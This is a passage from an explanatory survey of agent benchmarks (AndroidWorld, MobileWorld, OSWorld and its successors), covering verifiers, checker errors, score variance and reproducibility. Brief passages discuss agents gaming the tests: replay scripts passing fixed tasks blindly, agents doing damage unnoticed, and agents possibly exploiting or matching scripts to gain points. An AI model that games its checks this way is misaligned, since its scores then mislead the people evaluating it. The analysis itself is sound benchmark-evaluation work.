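Agents usually passed without following the developer's reference solution. The median overlap between an agent's commands and the solution's was 21.4%. One task was to extract login details from a recording of network traffic. The reference solution used ettercap, while agents used tshark and some Python. Both approaches passed the tests, so a pass doesn't show that an agent knows the tools practitioners use. Agents sometimes failed because they didn't know these tools. Asked for a file in the DjVu format, one agent spent 56 turns building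 it byte by byte, although two programs for making such files were already installed. In 55.3% of failed runs, the agent never used a specialised tool that appeared in the reference solution.

Chu and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.20 between models' scores on TerminalWorld and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and conclude that the two measure different abilities. They may be right, since 91% of the commands in TerminalWorld's reference solutions don't appear in Terminal-Bench's, but the correlation is weak evidence. With eight models, its 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8. The harnesses may also have differed, because the Terminal-Bench scores were the officially reported ones. GPT-5.5 is the most striking case, with almost 83% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 53.5% on TerminalWorld. In *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement*, however, it passed only 21 of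 36 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks (58%) in the unmodified Terminus 2 harness. Different harnesses could therefore explain much of the apparent gap between the benchmarks.

TerminalWorld's comparison of harnesses shows that technical errors can look like differences in ability. With Opus 4.7, Terminus 2 scored 62.5% and OpenHands scored 45.0%. But in about 43 of the 200 OpenHands runs, the software failed before the agent could start. Without such runs, Terminus 2 scores 64.8% and OpenHands 57.3%, and the gap shrinks from 17.5 points to 7.5.

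Chu and colleagues note that most of the recordings are planned demonstrations, not records of someone trying to fix a problem, so they show what developers chose to present to others. ShellBench, a newer benchmark described in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026), takes its everyday tasks from patterns in anonymised interactions with AI systems. Those interactions are closer to what people ask agents to do, but they leave out work that people don't yet give to an AI.

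## AndroidWorld: phone tasks with changing details

AndroidWorld has 116 tasks on an Android phone, and their details change from run to run. An agent may have to text one number in the first run and a different number in the second, whereas a Terminal-Bench task gives every agent the same instruction and files. *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark partly to measure how much changing these details affects results. The benchmark's verifiers mostly read the phone's files, databases and settings.

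### Setting up and resetting the phone

The phone is an emulator, a program that imitates a Pixel 6 running Android 13. Its 20 apps include a calendar, a recipe collection, an expense tracker and the system settings. Rawles and colleagues chose apps that work without a login and keep their data on the phone, and they fixed the version of each one. These choices make runs repeatable but exclude most shopping, banking and social media apps.

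The agent sees a screenshot and an accessibility tree. It can tap, long-press, scroll, type, press "home" or "back", open an app by name, answer a question, and declare the task complete or impossible. The software also includes functions such as `send_text_message`, which Rawles and colleagues kept separate from the core action space. An agent with access to `send_text_message` could pass a texting task without opening the messaging app. Each task allows between 10 and 120 steps, roughly twice as many as a person needs.

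Each task has its own code for setup, checking and cleanup. For a texting task, the setup code empties the message database and sets the clock to 15 October 2023 on every run, so "tomorrow" is always the same day. After the run, the checking code searches the database for a message with the right number and text, and the cleanup code empties the database again.

In 25 of the 116 tasks, the agent has to answer a question, such as which events are in the calendar on a given date. The setup code adds the events that answer the question and puts random events on other dates so that they can't change the answer. The success checks for seven tasks rely on what the screen shows, for example because the agent has to enter a time in the timer without starting it.

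### One template with two sets of details

In one template, the agent has to add an expense to the Pro Expense app. A random number generator picks the details, starting from a number called the seed, so the same seed always gives the same details. The first version below comes from a run published in H Company's *Android World Task*, and the second is invented.

| | First version | Second version |
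|---|---|---|
| Name | Therapy Sessions | Concert Tickets |
| Amount | $307.01 | $45.00 |
| Category | Health Care | Social |
| Note | I may repeat this | Paid by card |
| Finding the category | Swipe along a row of buttons | Already visible |

H Company's agent opened the app and typed the name and amount without much trouble, but the "Health Care" category was off the screen. The agent swiped along the row three times without effect, probably because it swiped too low. A later swipe, higher up, brought the category into view at step 12, and the agent finished at step 17. Rawles and colleagues allowed 12 steps for this task, so the run would have failed under their limit.

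The same program checks both versions. It looks in the app's database for a row that matches the expense in the instruction. In the first version, a row with the category "Food" fails. In the second, an agent that repeated its earlier taps and typing would add the therapy sessions again and fail.

As with WorkArena, the success check has to be right for task details that its author never saw. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* criticizes both benchmarks for not automatically verifying every version of their tasks. Random details can make a task impossible or already complete, although AndroidWorld's setup code reduces this risk.

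### How much the results varied

Rawles and colleagues built an agent, M3A, that scored 30.6% with GPT-4 Turbo. Two software engineers scored 80.0%, failing tasks mainly through misreadings and small mistakes such as a wrong file extension.

With three different seeds, M3A scored 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2%. The highest and lowest scores are about eight tasks apart. Ordinary variation between reruns could explain much of this gap, so these scores alone don't show that changing the task details affects performance.

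A second experiment separated the two causes. M3A attempted five of the tasks 20 times each, either with the same details every time or with new ones. It never managed to add the expense or edit a note when the details were fixed, but it did both fairly often when they changed, and the differences were statistically significant. Results on some tasks also varied when the details stayed the same.

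Rawles and colleagues traced the effect to particular details. M3A could add an expense under the visible categories "Housing" and "Social", but consistently failed with "Food" or "Other" because it didn't discover that the row of categories scrolled. The note task sometimes involves adding text at the top or bottom and sometimes replacing the whole note, which requires selecting and deleting the old text first.

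### Why repeating one version isn't enough

Suppose the category is visible in 60% of versions of the expense task, and an agent always passes when it's visible and always fails when it isn't. The agent scores about 60% across many random versions, but either 0% or 100% on a single fixed version, however often it tries.

Repeating the same version of a task can make a wrong conclusion about the whole task look more certain. If an agent fails all 20 attempts, a standard 95% interval for its pass rate runs from 0% to 16%. That is a fair estimate for the version tested but would be badly wrong for the whole task.

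A pass on a fixed version may also require no understanding of the screen. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* demonstrates this with a script that replays an agent's successful taps and typing without looking at anything. If the agent passes a task with probability *p* and makes *k* attempts, the chance of at least one success to copy is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *p* = 0.3 and *k* = 5, this is 83%. If the task always starts in the same state and the software always responds the same way, the script then passes every time, so it can score higher than the agent it copied.

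On 96 tasks from MobileWorld, a phone benchmark with fixed details, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.7%, and a script that replayed its successes scored 41.5%. On DigiWorld, where the task details, stored data, colours and starting screen all vary, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 45.7%, and a script that replayed its successes scored 6.9%. The few tasks this script passed were simple navigation tasks such as logging out, where the button is always in the same place.

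The script wasn't tested on AndroidWorld. It would presumably fail most of the 116 tasks, but about 20, such as taking one photo and turning on Bluetooth, have no details to change.

### What random details don't test

A new seed changes the expense but not the app, the position of its buttons or the wording of the instruction around the details. DigiWorld's results suggest that features like these also affect success. Changing only the task details moved Claude Opus 4.6's success rate by an average of 18.6 points, up or down. Changing only the colours and styling moved it by 16.1 points, and changing only the starting screen by 14.4. Part of each figure is chance, because the rates come from small numbers of runs, but the results don't suggest that details matter far more than appearance.

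Rawles and colleagues ran M3A on a different phone, a Pixel 5 with Android 12, and it scored 28.4%, close to its usual result. But an overall score can stay the same even when the agent completes a different set of tasks.

A bigger gap is that AndroidWorld doesn't test agents on unfamiliar apps. *HyMobileAgent* (2026) reports that the agent it introduces scored 82.6% on AndroidWorld but 42.0% on HyMobileWorld, which uses physical phones and Chinese apps. UI-Venus 1.5, a similar-sized model, scored 77.6% and 9.7%. HyMobileWorld's tasks may be harder, but that alone can't explain why the difference between the two agents grew from 5 points to 32. In *AndroidDaily* (2026), which tests agents on everyday closed-source apps, the best model scored 62.0%, and none of the models trained specifically to operate screens exceeded 42.3%.

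AndroidWorld also starts every task from a clean state. *AndroidFlux* (2026) instead starts agents at the point of a first error, and all four agent systems it compares did worse there than on the ordinary AndroidWorld tasks.

### Scores close to 100%

*Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (Favreau, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the public leaderboard listed five agents at 100% by 9 November 2026. All five scores were self-reported and came from a single trial. Even if these scores are accurate, an agent that passed all 116 tasks could have a true pass rate of about 97%.

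Published scores have also been hard to reproduce. FinalRun, one of the leading agents, has a published score of 97.4%, but *AndroidFlux* measured 71.6%. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AndroidWorld* page, which collects task-by-task results from agents' public records, lists it at 76.7%. *Coati* (2026) reports 59.9%. The runs may have used different models and settings, so the lower figures don't prove the published one wrong, but someone who installs FinalRun shouldn't expect 97.4%.

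Favreau and colleagues tested their own system, Minitap, more carefully. They chose three seeds in advance, never used them during development, and left AndroidWorld's official checks unchanged. Minitap passed 98.0% of runs, and 94.0% of tasks passed in all three. That works out to seven failures in 348 runs, each on a different task, so Minitap passed every task at least twice. An earlier version passed 83.2% of runs, and 15% of its tasks passed in some runs but not others.

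But new seeds only test whether an agent can handle new details. Favreau and colleagues developed Minitap on other versions of the same 116 tasks, and a few of their improvements activate on instruction wording that stays the same across seeds. On a second benchmark that they hadn't used in development, the same improvements raised the score by 7.1 points (95% interval −0.5 to 14.7), compared with 14.8 on AndroidWorld.

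A harness can supply a missing ability. One task, for example, requires transcribing words that appear one after another in a video, which is difficult for an agent that sees only occasional screenshots. All three agents in Stanford AIMS Lab's record failed it. Minitap, which includes a separate video analyser, passed every task at least once.

General-purpose models without such elaborate systems score lower. *HyMobileAgent* lists Gemini 3.1 at 80.2%, GPT-5.4-Pro at 70.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 56.0%. Agents can also pass tasks without using the phone's screen. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), Opus 4.7 scored 71.8% through a command line.

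### MobileWorld: longer tasks with fixed details

Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *MobileWorld*, a harder successor, because agents were scoring high on AndroidWorld. Of its 201 tasks, 62.2% involve more than one app, compared with 9.5% in AndroidWorld. An agent using GPT-5 needed an average of 27.8 steps per task, compared with 14.3 on AndroidWorld.

MobileWorld adds shopping, social media and workplace chat. Like WebArena, it replaces commercial services with open-source software that the tester runs, such as Mattermost in place of Slack. The verifier queries these services' databases for 95 tasks and inspects the phone's storage for another 74. For the remaining 32, it checks the agent's answer or records kept by modified apps.

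Two groups of tasks test abilities that AndroidWorld doesn't. In 45 tasks, the instruction leaves out essential information. For example, the agent may have to email Kevin when his address isn't on the phone, so it must ask a user simulated by GPT-4.1, which has the address. In another 40 tasks, the agent uses both the screen and tool calls, for instance to fetch a document from the code-hosting site GitHub and then send a summary in the chat app.

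Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 scored about the same on the 116 tasks that use only the screen, at 55.6% and 54.0%. On tasks where they had to ask for missing information, Gemini scored 24.4% and GPT-5 scored 62.2%. Gemini asked an average of 0.36 questions per task, so in most of these tasks it asked none.

However, MobileWorld does not vary task details as AndroidWorld does. Every task starts from the same saved state with the same instruction, which is why the replay script did so well. The benchmark also depends on some outside services. The researchers who built the script left out 40 tasks because they lacked access to the online tools, and another 57 because the chat and social media servers were unstable on their machines. Eight shopping tasks failed with the same error message in every run of every model, which suggests those tasks were broken.

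GPT-5 had the best overall score in the original tests, 51.7%. By July 2026, *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) had reported 82.1% for a 27-billion-parameter model on the screen-only tasks, with the usual limit of 50 steps. Doubling the limit raised this to 85.5%, or four more tasks. The rise from about 55% is far too large to be chance, but because the tasks are fixed, the scores don't measure how well the model would do if the names, dates and amounts changed.

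## OSWorld: desktop tasks checked by the final state of the machine

OSWorld has 369 tasks on a Linux desktop with ordinary programs such as a web browser, a spreadsheet and an image editor. Nearly every task has its own checking script, which inspects the machine after the agent stops (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, *OSWorld*, 2024). The best agent in the paper's tests scored 12.24%. By August 2026, the top score was 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official results. The benchmark's maintainers rewrote many of the checks between those two results, so part of the rise may come from changes to the test.

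### Setting up the desktop

Each task runs in a virtual machine, a program that imitates a complete computer. Before each run, the tester restores the machine from a snapshot, a saved copy of its entire state. A setup file then downloads the documents for the task, opens the right program and adjusts the windows if necessary. Many tasks therefore begin partway through a piece of work. In one, a presentation is already open and the instruction is "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please."

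Nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours writing the tasks and checks. They took ideas from forums, tutorials and video tips, and adapted 84 tasks from other benchmarks. Of the 369 tasks, 101 involve more than one program.

Like MobileWorld, OSWorld gives every agent the same instruction and starting state for a given task. An early experiment suggests that small changes to that state can greatly affect an agent's performance. On 28 tasks that an agent based on GPT-4V often passed, Xie and colleagues moved the windows, shrank them or covered the screen with unrelated programs. The agent's success rate fell by 60% to 80%.

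### Screenshots in, Python out

The agent can receive a screenshot, an accessibility tree, both, or a screenshot with numbered boxes drawn over the elements. In the first tests, GPT-4V scored 5.26% with screenshots alone and 12.17% with the accessibility tree added. Newer models no longer need the tree, and none of the leading entries in the official results use it.

The agent replies with Python code for pyautogui, a library that controls the mouse and keyboard. For example, `pyautogui.click(300, 540)` clicks a point on the screen, and `pyautogui.hotkey('ctrl', 'alt', 't')` presses the shortcut that opens a terminal. The agent can also use three special actions: `WAIT` to let time pass, `DONE` to end the run, and `FAIL` to declare the task impossible.

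One action can contain several clicks or a loop, so a single step may do much more than a tap in AndroidWorld. The agent can also type commands into a terminal window. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed OSWorld, estimates that about 15% of the tasks can be done using only the terminal.

### Fetching and comparing

When the agent stops or runs out of steps, OSWorld may first prepare the machine for checking, for instance by saving a file or reopening a program. A *getter* function then fetches the evidence, and an *evaluator* function compares it with a target. If the task is to delete Amazon's cookies from the browser, the getter reads the browser's cookies and the evaluator checks that none belong to Amazon.

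Xie and colleagues wrote 134 evaluator functions, because each program keeps its evidence in a different place:

| Program | What the verifier can fetch |
|---|---|
| LibreOffice | The finished spreadsheet, document or presentation |
| Chrome | Open pages, cookies and the HTML of websites |
| Thunderbird (email) | Files in the user's profile, some of which it has to decrypt, or the text of an unsent message |
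| VLC (media player) | The player's status, its settings or an output file |
| VS Code (code editor) | Settings, or information from an extension installed for the purpose |
| GIMP (image editor) | The saved image or the program's settings |

If the right answer changes over time, such as a researcher's citation count, the getter looks up the current value during grading. Some evaluators give partial credit, for example for a document close to the expected one, so an OSWorld score isn't strictly a pass rate.

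As in WebArena and WorkArena, an agent can pass despite doing damage elsewhere, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluators do little to check for this. The final state may not show how the agent did the task either. In one case, an agent was told to use GIMP to cut a section out of a video but used the command-line tool ffmpeg instead. Inspecting the resulting clip wouldn't show which program had made it.

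### Thirty impossible tasks

Of the 369 tasks, 30 (8.1%) are impossible, usually because they require a feature that the program has dropped or never had. The agent passes these tasks by sending `FAIL`. This tests whether it can distinguish a missing feature from one it hasn't found yet, but it also rewards agents that give up easily.

An agent that immediately sent `FAIL` on every task would score 8.1%. In the first tests, no agent working from screenshots alone scored more than 5.80%. The impossible tasks include 10 of the 26 for GIMP and 5 of the 23 for VS Code, so an agent that always sent `FAIL` would pass 31% of the tasks for those two programs combined. The best model that Xie and colleagues tested passed 27%. Giving up can't account for much of a total score above 80%, but a score on the GIMP tasks alone is still weak evidence of skill at image editing.

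The designers were sometimes wrong about which tasks were impossible. They had assumed that VS Code's background couldn't be customised in a certain way, so the verifier counted it as a failure when agents did this by installing an extension. According to Dong and colleagues, another task involves the battery percentage, but the virtual machine has no battery data. The designers hadn't marked this task as impossible, so an agent that correctly sent `FAIL` would presumably be marked as failing.

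### The repair of July 2025

In July 2025, XLANG Lab, which maintains OSWorld, released a repaired version called OSWorld-Verified. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (XLANG Lab, 2025) describes about 300 problems reported by companies and researchers. About ten people spent two months fixing them, although the original team had already spent more than 400 hours on four rounds of checks.

Some problems came from changes to websites. The site speedtest.net removed a CSV export button that one task depended on, and the car-rental site Budget.com began showing CAPTCHAs. Timing also caused problems. One task asks the agent to copy a screenshot to the cursor's position in a document, and the setup script presses the down key eight times to put the cursor on the ninth line. If the word processor hadn't finished loading, the setup failed before the agent started.

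Many checks were also too narrow. One instruction is to join two CSV files, but it doesn't specify what to do with the second file's header row. Another is to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document, which have an empty line between them. A person might reasonably double-space that line or leave it alone, so the repaired check has to accept both.

XLANG Lab mostly changed the checks and kept the instructions so that old and new scores would be easier to compare. It made checks accept alternative solutions and small differences in colour and formatting, and replaced some checks of a page's HTML with checks of its URL. When it changed an instruction, it often added a restriction, such as using only a program's built-in features.

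These repairs probably raised scores, since most of them turned false failures into passes or made broken tasks possible again. Comparing scores from before and after July 2025 would therefore exaggerate agents' progress. Epoch AI found that about 10% of the instructions had changed again since the repair. Many people also still call the repaired benchmark "OSWorld", so the name alone doesn't identify the version. The number of tasks varies too, because XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* page allows testers to leave out eight tasks that involve Google Drive, which reduces the total to 361.

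### Errors that survived the repair

Epoch AI's review covers a version released after the repair. One author examined every task, and the other gave a second opinion on a random sample. They estimate that about 10% of the tasks still have serious errors, a rate they consider typical of AI benchmarks.

One faulty check is too lenient. A spreadsheet is open at 260% zoom, and the user complains that the cells are too big and asks the agent to "zoom out a little bit". The verifier checks only that the zoom level has gone down. An agent that clicks the far end of the zoom bar may shrink the sheet to an unreadable 10% and still pass. The check could require a zoom level within a certain range, but the instruction doesn't specify one, and a range that was too narrow would fail agents that made a sensible choice.

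Another check is too strict. The agent has to show cars available for pickup at Boston's airport "from the 10th to the 11th of next month", sorted by number of seats. The instruction gives no times, but the verifier requires noon for both pickup and return. An agent that enters the right dates, sorts the list and leaves both times at 10 a.m. fails. Another agent might pass simply because the site had noon already selected.

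Some tasks have wrong or undefined answers. For one calculation, the reference answer is 24.93, but Epoch AI gets 25.27. Another task refers to an "IMDB Top 30 list" that Epoch AI couldn't identify. In a third, the user asks what to do about a browser that keeps opening an unwanted page. Advice would be a natural reply, but the verifier checks whether the agent changed the settings.

Other instructions are ambiguous but not clearly wrong. One is to align the first text box on a slide to the right, which could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it. On some slides, the box is also part of a group. Epoch AI's two authors disagreed about whether this task was fair. The intended answer was to align only the text in the top box. An agent that knew how to do this could still fail by guessing the other meaning.

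About 10% of the tasks depend on live websites. In one, the agent must find the cheapest hotel in New York for the following weekend, and the verifier checks for elements at exact positions in TripAdvisor's HTML. If TripAdvisor rearranged the page, every agent would fail the task. XLANG Lab now marks such tasks as likely to change and has replaced some of the most troublesome sites.

### How the step budget changes scores

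Xie and colleagues gave agents 15 steps per task. Official results now usually allow 100, and some models have scores at several limits:

| Model | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 58.1% | 62.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.2% | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.1% | 35.8% | 35.6% |
| OpenAI o3 | 9.1% | 17.2% | 23.0% |

Raising the limit from 15 to 100 steps added 20 points to Sonnet 4.5's score, or about 72 of 361 tasks. Raising it to 50 gave three quarters of that gain. Each score comes from a single run, so the smaller differences are less certain. Another system on the leaderboard, Agent S3 with GPT-5, ran ten times, and its scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If other systems vary about as much, two runs under identical conditions would usually differ by no more than 4 points. Sonnet 4.5's gain of 4.8 points between 50 and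 100 steps is therefore probably real, but Sonnet 4's loss of 2.5 points could easily be chance.

Most of the tasks are short. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) provides a sequence of human actions for every task. Epoch AI reports from this work that the median task takes 6 actions, such as clicks or text entries, and that only about 12% take more than 20. Abhyankar and colleagues also compared 16 agents with the human sequences and found that the leading ones took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary. At that rate, an agent would need between 8 and 16 steps for a 6-step task, so even a typical task might not fit into 15 steps.

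The ordinary score doesn't reflect this inefficiency. The best agent in Abhyankar and colleagues' comparison scored 42.5% on OSWorld but only 17.4% on their strictest measure, which accounts for efficiency. In the system they timed, later steps could take three times as long as early ones, because the model had to process a growing record of what it had already done. One agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which takes most people less than 30 seconds.

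### Verdicts checked by hand

A human review of OSWorld-Verified suggests that its scripts rarely pass failed attempts but often reject successful ones. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 361 tasks with 50 steps each. The scripts passed 55.9% of the tasks, or about 202. The researchers audited all of these and found no false passes.

Two researchers who specialise in such agents then reviewed the roughly 159 failures. One identified 37 false failures and the other 35, and they agreed on 34. Counting those 34 as successes would raise the agent's score to about 65%. By this estimate, the scripts rejected one in seven of the agent's successful runs.

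Some scripts failed agents that had completed the task. In one case, the agent changed Chrome's language to Korean with shell commands instead of the settings menu. The script failed the agent, presumably because it didn't check where the commands had made the change. In another, the agent had to name a photo after the mountain it showed. The script accepted "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg" but not the agent's choice, "Mount Huashan.jpg".

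A few of the corrections are more debatable. In one case, a table used columns A and B, and the agent put a new column in D, but the script checked only C. The instruction didn't specify a position, but some users would object to the gap. If both reviewers were lenient in such cases, the true number of false failures would be somewhat lower.

The lack of false passes is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that some checks are too lenient. The zoom check gives a wrong result only if an agent zooms out extremely far, which a competent agent has no reason to do. Finding no false passes among about 202 passes is also compatible with a true false-pass rate of up to about 1.5%. A less careful agent, or one that had learned to exploit the scripts, might get more false passes.

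Dong and colleagues found a similar pattern in 57 recorded failures from three other OSWorld runs. Eight were false failures, and two came from broken tasks.

### OSWorld-Pro: credit for each subgoal

An agent's score on an OSWorld task also doesn't show how far it got before failing. Suppose the task is to download a photo, crop it, insert it into a report and export the report as a PDF. An agent that fails only at the export leaves no PDF and gets a zero, the same as an agent that never found the photo.

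*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 305 new tasks divided into 2,814 subgoals, an average of 9.2 per task. Most subgoals depend on earlier ones. The tasks involve an average of 3.45 programs, compared with 1.34 in OSWorld, and some use less common programs or other versions of Linux.

For each step of a recorded run, people noted which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the step made progress toward it or completed it. Labeling a single task took 5 to 20 hours, and the project produced 67,264 labels. Wang and colleagues used the labels to test model judges, then had the best one, GPT-5.6 Sol, grade new runs.

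GPT-5.6 Sol's judgments of whether the agent had completed a subgoal matched the human labels in 94.1% of cases, close to the 95.6% agreement between independent human reviewers. The model was much worse at recognising impossible subgoals, so the benchmark uses human labels for those.

The main score is the share of tasks in which the agent completed every possible subgoal, so one wrong judgment can change the result for the task. If the judge's errors were independent, it would get all nine or so subgoals right in only about 57% of tasks. Errors probably cluster in difficult runs, which would make the real figure higher, but agreement on subgoals still overstates the judge's reliability on whole tasks.

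| Model | Tasks with every possible subgoal completed | Possible subgoals completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 93.1% |
| MiniMax M3 | 28.9% | 52.5% |

Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol completed almost the same share of tasks. But assuming that failed tasks had a typical number of subgoals, Opus 5 missed more than half of the subgoals in the tasks it failed, while GPT-5.6 Sol missed about a quarter, so a person taking over from GPT-5.6 Sol would usually have had less left to do. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the judge, but it didn't rank itself first, which is mild evidence against favouritism.

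MiniMax M3, an open-weight model, scored 75.2% on OSWorld, 8 points behind Opus 5, but trailed it by 47 points on OSWorld-Pro. There, 39% of its clicks made progress, compared with 89% of Opus 5's, and it often missed basic targets such as a window's close button. It passed 40.2% of the tasks with less common programs and 10.1% of those on other versions of Linux. Its OSWorld score may therefore have depended on familiarity with the standard Ubuntu desktop. OSWorld-Pro's tasks are also longer, so unfamiliar screens may explain only part of the drop.

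The step-by-step record also shows wasted effort. In one run, Opus 5 completed every subgoal but spent 59 steps in a row on irrelevant actions. On impossible subgoals, it stopped after an average of 9.5 steps, while Sonnet 5 continued for an average of 39.8.

### Scores on the official board

XLANG Lab runs the agent itself for most entries on the official board, but it also accepts results from trusted institutions that share their recorded runs. As of 7 August 2026, Intelligence-Indeed Agent was first with 90.2%, and the board marks its entry as using code. Claude Fable 5, whose entry has no such mark, followed with 86.0%, and Claude Opus 5 had 83.4%. All three scores come from single runs with 100 steps. Steel.dev lists Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max at 86.1%, but that is the company's own figure.

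These scores are well above the 72.36% that people achieved in the original study. But those people were computer science students who hadn't used the programs before, and they worked on the tasks before the repair, so the comparison doesn't show that agents are better than someone who uses a spreadsheet every day.

The leading scores are also close to the point where checking errors could matter more than ability. In Cui and colleagues' review, the scripts accepted only about 86% of the successful runs. If that rate applied to every agent, one that completed all the tasks would score 86%, the same as Fable 5. Intelligence-Indeed Agent has scored higher, so the rate can't be the same for every agent and version. XLANG Lab may have fixed more checks since the review, or the agent may tend to choose solutions that the scripts recognise. At this level, an agent could gain a few points by matching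 the scripts more closely, without completing any more tasks.

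## OSWorld 2.0: long desktop work scored by many checkpoints

Most tasks in the first OSWorld take a person only a few minutes, and the best agents now complete more than 80% of them. On 26 June 2026, XLANG Lab introduced OSWorld 2.0, which has 108 much longer tasks. Annotators estimated that the median task would take a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In the first tests, the best agent met every requirement on 20.6% of the tasks, but its average partial score was 54.8%. Companies often publish only the partial score, so a headline figure may not show how many tasks an agent fully completed.

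The tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* include filling in a visa application, editing a video and rebuilding a machine part in design software from a drawing. A small group of trained annotators wrote about 90% of the tasks, taking ideas from their own work, online discussions and tutorials. About 65% require at least two programs or websites. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task when limited to one per step, while tasks in the first OSWorld took about 30 steps.

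### Websites, messages and a simulated user

Much of this work involves email, banking or team chat, so XLANG Lab hosts 31 websites of its own. MailHub stands in for Gmail, for example, and VaultBank for an online bank. Most of the sites have invented names, partly so that an agent that closes a tab doesn't look for the real Gmail. A setup program writes each site's data before the run, and the verifier reads the data afterwards, so it can check what the bank or the expense system has on record. Agents can still search the open web.

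In ten tasks, new information arrives while the agent is working. In one, the agent must fill in a purchase-order form according to rules that a manager has posted in the team chat. A new message then makes an exception for a camera, and a later one raises the limit for hardware from $1,000 to $2,000 and names a different supplier. An agent that read the rules only once would fill in the form incorrectly, even if it followed them perfectly. Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each completed three of the ten tasks. That is a larger share than on the benchmark as a whole, but ten tasks are too few to show that these are easier.

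Some tasks also include a simulated user, a language model that answers the agent's questions using only facts supplied by the task's author. Six tasks test whether an agent knows when to ask. In the visa task, the applicant's bank certificate shows $12,000, but the programme costs $18,000. A warning on the site states that applications with insufficient funds will be rejected. The agent should stop and ask for better evidence, but weaker agents submitted the application anyway. Claude Sonnet 4.6 plays the user, and reviewers judged all its replies reasonable in a test with prepared situations from 20 tasks, so bad answers from the simulated user are unlikely to explain many failures.

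### An expense claim from start to score

In another task, the user has attended NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and given a talk at Stanford. The agent has to claim back the registration fee, flights and accommodation. The reimbursement policy is open in a word processor, and the email, bank and expense sites are open in browser tabs. A new email can also change the plan, and there can be an inconsistency that the agent should ask the user about.

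Opus 4.7 took 493 steps:

- **Up to step 9**, it read the policy, which lists an account code for each type of expense and the required attachments.
- **From step 10**, it searched the inbox for receipts. One, for four nights in Menlo Park, lists the nightly rate, a service fee and taxes before the total of $2,353.99, so the agent had to choose the right figure.
- **At step 139**, it opened an old claim to find the user's employee number and cost centre, which don't appear anywhere else.
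- **At step 249**, it filtered the bank's records to compare four travel charges with the receipts.
- **At step 274**, it ran a Python script that assembled three attachments from screenshots.
- **At step 290**, it filled in the first page of the new claim.
- **At step 492**, it submitted the claim with five expense lines and the attachments.

The verifier gave this run a partial score of 0.76. The agent had entered the wrong location for a daily allowance and left some images out of the attachments. The run failed by binary completion. The partial score also doesn't necessarily mean that the agent saved the user 76% of the work, because someone would still have to find the mistakes in a claim that looked finished.

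The agent also came close to its limit of 500 steps. With a limit of 300, it would have stopped soon after starting the form, without submitting anything.

### How the verifier awards points

Tasks have an average of 27.25 checkpoints, some worth more than others. The verifier checks them against the final state of the desktop and websites, so the agent can meet them in any order. In OSWorld-Pro, by contrast, Wang and colleagues had a model judge progress from the recorded steps.

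One task is to black out every spider in a 19-second video game clip without altering the rest. Opus 4.7 scored 0.69 with a video that had the right length and covered most of the spiders. About 8.5 seconds in, the black box was on the wrong side of the picture, so it got no credit for that checkpoint. It also lost points for boxes so large that they hid the background.

Programs score most checkpoints. Model judges account for 11.53% of the total score, and for no more than half of the score on any one task. They answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether an email suits its context. Sonnet 4.6, the judge for official runs, agreed with people on 98.5% of these checkpoints in a test on 20 tasks.

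Errors at that rate would change the overall partial score by less than 0.2 points. Binary completion, like the main score in OSWorld-Pro, is more sensitive to such errors. If model-judged checkpoints have average weight, a typical task has about three. The judge would get all three right about 95.5% of the time if its errors were independent.

### Why the two scores are so far apart

A long task gives an agent many chances to make a mistake that costs it the pass. If a task has *n* checkpoints and the agent meets each one with probability *q*, independently of the others, its chance of meeting them all is

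*q*ⁿ

With *n* = 27, an agent that met 95% of the checkpoints (*q* = 0.95) would complete only about 25% of the tasks.

Checkpoints within a task are correlated. If they were independent, an agent with Claude Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8% would complete about one task in ten million, but Opus 4.8 completed about one in five. An agent that understands a task tends to meet many of its checkpoints, and an early misunderstanding can cause it to miss several.

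The two scores also show how well an agent did on the tasks it failed. With *b* for binary completion and *s* for the partial score, the average score on failed tasks is

(*s* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

For Opus 4.8, this is 34.2 / 79.4, or about 43%, so its typical failed run was well short of finishing the task. A separate analysis of four other models found a similar result, with a median score of 0.44 among runs that earned any points.

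Agents often stopped too soon. Annotators judged that Opus 4.7 ended 86 of its 108 runs with important work undone or doubts unresolved, and that GPT-5.5 did so in 90. Detecting and repairing errors took up less than 7% of any model's activity.

Completion also fell as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 completed 24% of the tasks that would take a person less than 45 minutes, and Opus 4.7 completed 20%. None of the four models compared completed any of the 17 longest tasks, which would take a person at least 163 minutes. For a single model, zero out of 17 is still compatible with a true completion rate of up to about 18%.

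The choice of measure can change how two models compare. When both could send several actions per step, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had nearly equal partial scores, at 49.5% and 48.9%. But GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of the tasks, compared with 18.2% for Opus 4.7. That difference is five or six tasks, so it could be due to chance.

### Audits for false passes and false failures

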